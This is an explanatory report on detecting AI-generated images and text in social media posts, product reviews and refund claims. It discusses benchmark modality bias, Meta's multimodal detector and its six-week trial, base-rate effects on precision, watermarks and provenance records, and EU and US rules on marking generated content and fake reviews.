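With the best training data, the detector using both text and image scored 52.1%, compared with 43.7% for text alone and 34.8% for images alone. Guessing would score about 33%. The text-only score suggests that the false captions still differed in style from the true ones. In a test of only true pairs and miscaptioned images, each caption appeared just once, and a text-only detector did best, at 64.8%.

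VERITE tests whether captions are true, but its design would also work for generated posts. If every human-written review appeared once with an authentic photo and once with a generated one, a detector couldn't tell from the text which photos were generated.

### Checking each post for bias

A detector can need both text and image on average across a dataset, yet need only one of them for many of the posts. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to label each post automatically as image-biased, text-biased or balanced by taking a majority vote of three methods.

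The first method compares detectors that receive only the image, only the text or both. It divides credit between the two inputs using Shapley values, which reduce to a simple rule in this case. A post is image-biased if only the image detector classifies it correctly, text-biased if only the text detector does, and balanced if both succeed or both fail. The second method uses a vision-language model's last attention layer to measure how strongly the image and the words influence its answer. The third separates the main object and key words from the rest of the post, then estimates whether the image, the text or their combination most affects the verdict.

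Three people rated 300 posts from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, and 300 from MMFakeBench. They judged about three quarters of each sample to be balanced. The vote matched their ratings on 79.3% of the Fakeddit posts and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench posts, compared with 71.7% and 68.3% for the best single method. The vote's figures are less impressive given that labelling every post balanced would have scored about 75% and 74%. In MMFakeBench, the vote identified only 9 of the roughly 39 image-biased posts.

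The labels also depend on which detectors are used to produce them. When Lin and colleagues replaced one detector at a time, agreement fell as low as 68.3% on Fakeddit and 60.0% on MMFakeBench, both worse than labelling every post balanced. The text-bias labels did predict the behaviour of one detector, HAMMER, well. On MMFakeBench posts labelled text-biased, hiding 60% of the text lowered its accuracy by 28.6 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for hiding 60% of the image. On image-biased posts, hiding part of the image lowered its accuracy by only 3.6 points.

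Lin and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, one large model given only the images from MMFakeBench and another given only the text each classified all 400 validation posts correctly. People thought most such posts required both, so the models probably found clues that people don't use, such as differences between the sources of the true and false posts. Lin and colleagues suggest keeping only the balanced posts in benchmarks, but on MMFakeBench a detector could still pass the resulting test with either input alone.

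## Running a detector on a platform

A platform that runs a detector has to deal with the fact that most posts are authentic, and it has to decide what to do with the posts the detector flags. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, describes both problems in unusual detail in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*. Its detector analyzes a post's text as well as its image, and Meta ran it on live posts for six weeks.

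### How Meta built its detector

The detector is a small vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. An image encoder crops the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and turns it into 256 embeddings. A language model, Llama 3.2, takes these embeddings along with the post's title, body text, any words visible in the picture and, for a video, part of the transcript. It then outputs a yes or no on whether the post is AI-generated.

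The model first trained on describing more than 60 million pictures and on suggesting keywords and hashtags for social media images. It then learned to detect generated content from 30,000 posts labelled as generated and 170,000 labelled as not generated.

The team used a simple rule to label posts. A post counted as generated if its text or comments contained a phrase such as "AI art" or "Midjourney", or if the model from the keyword stage suggested an AI-related keyword or hashtag for it. Every other post counted as authentic. The team then grouped similar posts and kept the top groups after people had confirmed them. This collection runs continuously, so Meta can retrain the detector as new generators appear.

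A detector can get the right answer from a label such as "made with Midjourney" in the caption, without using the picture. The team therefore dropped 90% of the text information at random during training, which could mean that most posts lost their text or that each post lost most of it. The table shows the results, including those for a version trained with all the text.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
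|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| Instagram | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| Threads | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Overall | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Overall, trained with all the text | 95.6% | 50.0% |
| Overall, simple classifier on images only | 66.3% | 77.3% |

When trained with all the text, the detector was rarely wrong when it flagged a post, but it missed half of the generated posts. Presumably, the text of the missed posts contained no clue that they were generated, and their labels came from a comment or a suggested hashtag. The image-only classifier in the last row is a much simpler model, so comparing it with the detector doesn't measure what the text adds.

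The overall figures can't come from these three platforms alone, so the test probably included other posts too. For recall to be 85.3%, at least a fifth of the generated posts would have to come from Threads, but for precision to be 88.6%, fewer than a tenth of the flagged posts could come from there.

### Posts whose makers hide the AI

Meta labelled the test posts in the same way as the training posts, which is the main weakness of these results. Someone who generates a photo of a burnt pizza to get a refund won't name Midjourney in the caption, so posts like that are either missing from the test or labelled as authentic.

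Suppose a test has 10,000 posts, 1,500 of them labelled as generated. At Meta's overall rates, the detector flags 1,280 of the posts labelled as generated and 165 of those labelled as authentic. Now suppose that 500 of the posts labelled as authentic are really generated, including 100 of the 165 that were flagged. The true precision is then 1,380 out of 1,445, or 95.5%, which is higher than the published figure, but the true recall is only 1,380 out of 2,000, or 69%, well below the published one. The extra 400 misses would all be posts whose makers concealed their use of AI, which are the posts a fraud team most wants to find.

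The labels are also slightly circular, because the model from the keyword stage helped to assign them and the finished detector began as a copy of that model. The two models may therefore make the same mistakes.

In a test on outside data, Meta's detector was 86.0% accurate without further training, while the best of ten earlier detectors reached 62.6%. The data came from Chameleon, a public collection that includes highly realistic generated pictures. Meta's detector has clearly learned something from pictures as well as captions, but this test doesn't measure how well it handles a whole post from someone who wants to deceive.

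### Errors and explanations

Even with most of the text removed in training, the detector often falsely flagged posts with text about AI, so it may flag a person's own work because they mention a prompt or a model beside it. Most of the other errors Meta describes are failures to detect generated content. The detector did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as screenshots of PDFs, and on large images with a small generated area. It also missed videos in which only some frames were generated.

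Refund claims contain a lot of such material, including photos of receipts and of loaves with a patch of added mould. Giving the detector more image detail improves accuracy but requires more computation for every check. In short training runs, increasing the number of embeddings per picture from 256 to 1,024 raised accuracy on LOKI, a public set of unfamiliar images, from 79.3% to 85.9%.

Meta's researchers also trained versions that explain their answers, and these were less accurate. On LOKI, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.9% to 81.6%. The drop was larger on 200,000 examples from Meta's own data. The version that only answered yes or no had 88.9% precision and 78.5% recall, compared with 75.0% and 69.8% for the most accurate version that explained its answers. These figures and the reported accuracy imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 1.9% to 4.6%.

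The explanations are only partly reliable. The team counted one as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid. By that lenient standard, under 5% of explanations for images and over 10% for videos were wrong. The most common error was describing flaws that weren't there. In one published example, the explanation listed the "perfection" of a mosque courtyard as a sign of AI and described some odd reflections as possibly just skilful lighting. A photographer would have good grounds to contest that. A platform that wants explanations could use the yes-or-no version for the decision and another model to draft the reasons for a moderator to check.

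### Six weeks in production

Meta ran the detector on every post with more than 500 views, millions a day. It then added up the results for each creator and identified those who posted a lot of generated content. It exempted those with high engagement and demoted the rest, so that new and occasional users saw less of their work. A control group of users kept the old ranking.

After six weeks, the group with the detector had 0.21% more views among occasional users and 0.22% more sessions among young adults. These small gains in use don't show that the flags were right, because demoting dull posts of any origin might have the same effect. The exemption also matters because, in the CONVEX data from X, generated images were over-represented among the most popular misleading posts.

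Adding up results by creator is a good way to reduce false alarms. Suppose an honest creator has 20 posts, each with a 1.9% chance of being wrongly flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more flags is about 1 in 30,000. A creator whose 20 posts all use generated images would get about 17 flags. In practice, errors are not independent, because someone who writes about AI tools every week may get flagged every week. The method also needs several posts from each creator, and many reviewers post only once or twice. A rule based on views would never check a refund claim, because refund claims have no audience.

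### When few posts are generated

Meta's precision of 88.6% depends on the share of test posts that were generated, which the paper doesn't report. It is reasonable to assume 15%, the share in the training data, and the figures from the tests of explanations imply about 16%. At 15%, 15,000 of every 100,000 posts would be generated, and the detector would catch 12,795 of them. For 88.6% of its flags to be correct, it would also have to flag 1,646 of the 85,000 authentic posts, a false-positive rate of 1.9%.

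The next table keeps recall and the false-positive rate fixed and changes only the share of generated posts.

| Share generated | Correct flags per 100,000 posts | Wrong flags per 100,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12,795 | 1,646 | 89% |
| 5% | 4,265 | 1,840 | 70% |
| 1% | 853 | 1,917 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 1,935 | 4% |

At 1%, more than two thirds of the flagged posts are authentic. The version with explanations would have an even lower precision, about 13%.

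Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives the factor by which a flag raises the odds that a post is generated, here 85.3 / 1.94 ≈ 44. If 1% of posts are generated, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 44 to 99, a probability of 31%. To reach 95% precision with the same share of generated posts and the same recall, Meta would need to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.045%, more than 40 times lower.

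A platform also has to keep measuring these rates, because recall falls as generators improve. Checking a sample of flagged posts measures precision, but not how many generated posts the detector misses. If 1% of posts are generated, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain only one or two misses, and a moderator might not spot them either. It is easier to make test posts with current generators, put them through the platform's own upload process and count how many the detector catches, although these posts won't include every trick that real fraudsters use.

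### Choosing a response

A wrong flag does more harm if the platform removes the post than if it asks for another photo. Suppose that acting on a generated post does an amount of good B, and acting on an authentic one does an amount of harm C. If p is the probability that a flagged post is generated, acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

The ratios of harm to benefit in this table are invented. The last column shows how common generated posts must be before Meta's detector reaches the required precision.

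| Response | C / B | Precision needed | Share of posts that must be generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | 9 | 90% | 17% |
| Label it as AI-generated | 3 | 75% | 6.4% |
| Show it to fewer people | 1 | 50% | 2.2% |
| Ask for more proof | 0.25 | 20% | 0.6% |

If 1% of posts are generated, only asking for more proof is worthwhile. Other ratios would change these limits, but automatically removing posts based only on a detector's result is very hard to justify unless generated posts are common. Google's policy of generally removing the full post makes a mistake more harmful.

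The softer responses can also harm honest people. A platform that wrongly labels a post publicly accuses the person who posted it of faking. Demotion is less insulting, but the person may never find out about it and so can't appeal.

Human review of flagged posts only helps if the reviewers can tell generated posts from real ones. A platform with a million posts a day would have to check about 27,700 flagged ones if 1% were generated, which would take over 460 hours at a minute each. In the Amazon review test described earlier, people caught 36% of generated reviews and wrongly suspected 34% of real ones. If reviewers with those error rates also suspected a flagged post, the probability that it was generated would rise only from 31% to 32%. People may do better with photos. The students in the MiRAGeNews test spotted 60.3% of the generated pictures and rarely suspected authentic pairs, although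 those pictures came from older generators. Moderators are most useful when they have evidence that the detector never received, such as the order or the restaurant's menu.

A shop can get more evidence by asking the customer for further proof. Suppose 31% of flagged refund claims have generated photos, and the shop asks everyone whose claim was flagged to send the item back. If 90% of honest customers do so but only 20% of dishonest ones (both rates are invented), the share of dishonest claims falls to 9% among those who comply and rises to 78% among those who don't. About one in five of the customers who don't comply would still be honest, and may have thrown the broken item away. A shop wouldn't want a spilled drink back, so it would have to ask for a video or a second photo from another angle.

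A generator can make those too, but every extra picture is another chance to slip up, as the crab buyer in Suzhou did.

### Purchases and account behaviour

Proof of purchase is limited evidence that a review or refund claim is genuine. For a product review, it shows that someone paid for the item, but the fake reviewers Walsh met often ordered the product first so that they would have this proof. A diner who paid in cash may have no record that a review site can look up, and image models can now generate a convincing receipt. People who make fraudulent refund claims usually did buy the goods, so an order record can't establish whether the goods were damaged.

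Account behaviour can add a lot of evidence because it doesn't depend on the pixels or the words. Suppose a burst of claims from a new account is ten times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. If the detector's flag has raised the odds of fraud to 44 to 99, the burst raises them to 440 to 99, a probability of 82%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the flag and the burst are independent within each group.

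Organised rings can spread out their claims so that each account looks normal and no single shop can see the pattern. Honest people also open new accounts, sometimes to write their first review after a bad meal. A suspicious account is evidence of fraud, but a platform shouldn't record it as evidence that a model made the photo.

### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that describes how someone made or edited it. Content Credentials, which use a standard called C2PA, are the best-known kind. The signature lets software check that nobody has altered the record. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, either in an image's pixels or in a text's word choices.

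Records are easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and many upload systems discard the record when they recompress a picture, so a platform should read it before its own software processes the file. A genuine camera record doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a generated picture on a screen. The record also stays valid when someone posts an old photo of a flooded street with a false caption.

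Watermarks usually survive better, since they don't depend on attached data, but heavy editing can weaken them. In text, length is the main problem. One common design uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then makes the model favour one half. Human writing should land in the favoured half about 50% of the time. For a text of n words, of which g are in the favoured half, the detector calculates:

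z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose marked text lands in the favoured half 75% of the time, and the threshold allows at most one false alarm in 10,000 human reviews. The check would then find about 90% of marked reviews that are 97 words long (the Yelp average), but only about 10% of those that are 30 words long (the average in the Amazon sample). Rewriting some of the words lowers the detection rate further.

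A mark is therefore strong evidence of machine generation, but its absence means little. If 10% of suspicious photos are generated and 40% of those have a readable mark, finding no mark lowers the probability that a photo is generated only from 10% to about 6%. A mark also doesn't establish dishonesty, since an honest review reworded by a chatbot may carry one.

### The EU's duty to mark generated content

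The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December to those already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models.

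A review site can't rely on these marks yet. Technical standards for marking, and rules for making detection tools work together, are still being prepared, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Material in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, as the law firm Cobalt points out, so a fraudster can reuse an older generated photo. Someone running an open model at home can also switch off the marking.

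The Act exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied. The Commission's examples include correcting spelling and grammar. A chatbot that turns a few notes into three paragraphs does much more than that, so its text would probably need a mark.

Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, have a separate duty to tell the public about deepfakes and about AI-generated text on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control. This could affect a news site. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so an ordinary customer who generates a photo of a burnt pizza has no duty under the Act to label it, though they may still be committing fraud.

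### The US rule on fake reviews

US law focuses on whether content is deceptive rather than how it was made. Since 21 October 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has barred businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) includes the rule's text. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

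The rule has no separate ban on AI writing. In announcing it, the FTC gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by someone who doesn't exist, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). An honest review reworded by a chatbot misrepresents none of these things, so the rule is closer to Amazon's and Trustpilot's policies than to Yelp's. FTC staff guidance adds that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write in a review.

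The FTC has stepped up enforcement on reviews, but mostly against familiar tricks. It sent warning letters to ten companies on 22 December 2025 (KJK, *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement*, 2026). The supplement seller TruHeight has to pay $750,000 in a case that also covered health claims. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees and vendors wrote reviews and that customers got free products or discounts for five-star ones. In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, without admitting liability, over allegations that included misleading customers about its reviews (D'Innocenzio, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions reviews written by AI.

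The agency has also cancelled its settlement order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, which it sued in September 2024. It did so on the day of the warning letters, having concluded that the alleged facts broke no law and that the order burdened AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. A review platform therefore shouldn't expect US regulators to stop such reviews by acting against toolmakers.

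The rule also exempts businesses that merely host reviews, and the staff guidance confirms that hosts have no duty to investigate whether reviews are fake. But a host can still face legal action for what it says about the reviews. In 2024 the FTC charged the review platform Sitejabber with falsely claiming that its ratings and reviews came from customers who had experienced the product. A site that awards a "verified" badge based on a detector's score would be taking a similar risk.

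The rule matters most for detectors when a shop withholds the reviews they flag. A business may not claim that its page shows most or all of the reviews it received if it has hidden some for being negative. It may withhold reviews it reasonably believes are fake, provided it applies the same criteria to every review regardless of sentiment. A shop that ran its detector only on one-star reviews would fail that condition. If 1% of a shop's reviews were generated and its detector performed like Meta's, about seven in ten flagged reviews would be authentic, so a flag alone would be a poor basis for a reasonable belief that a review is fake.
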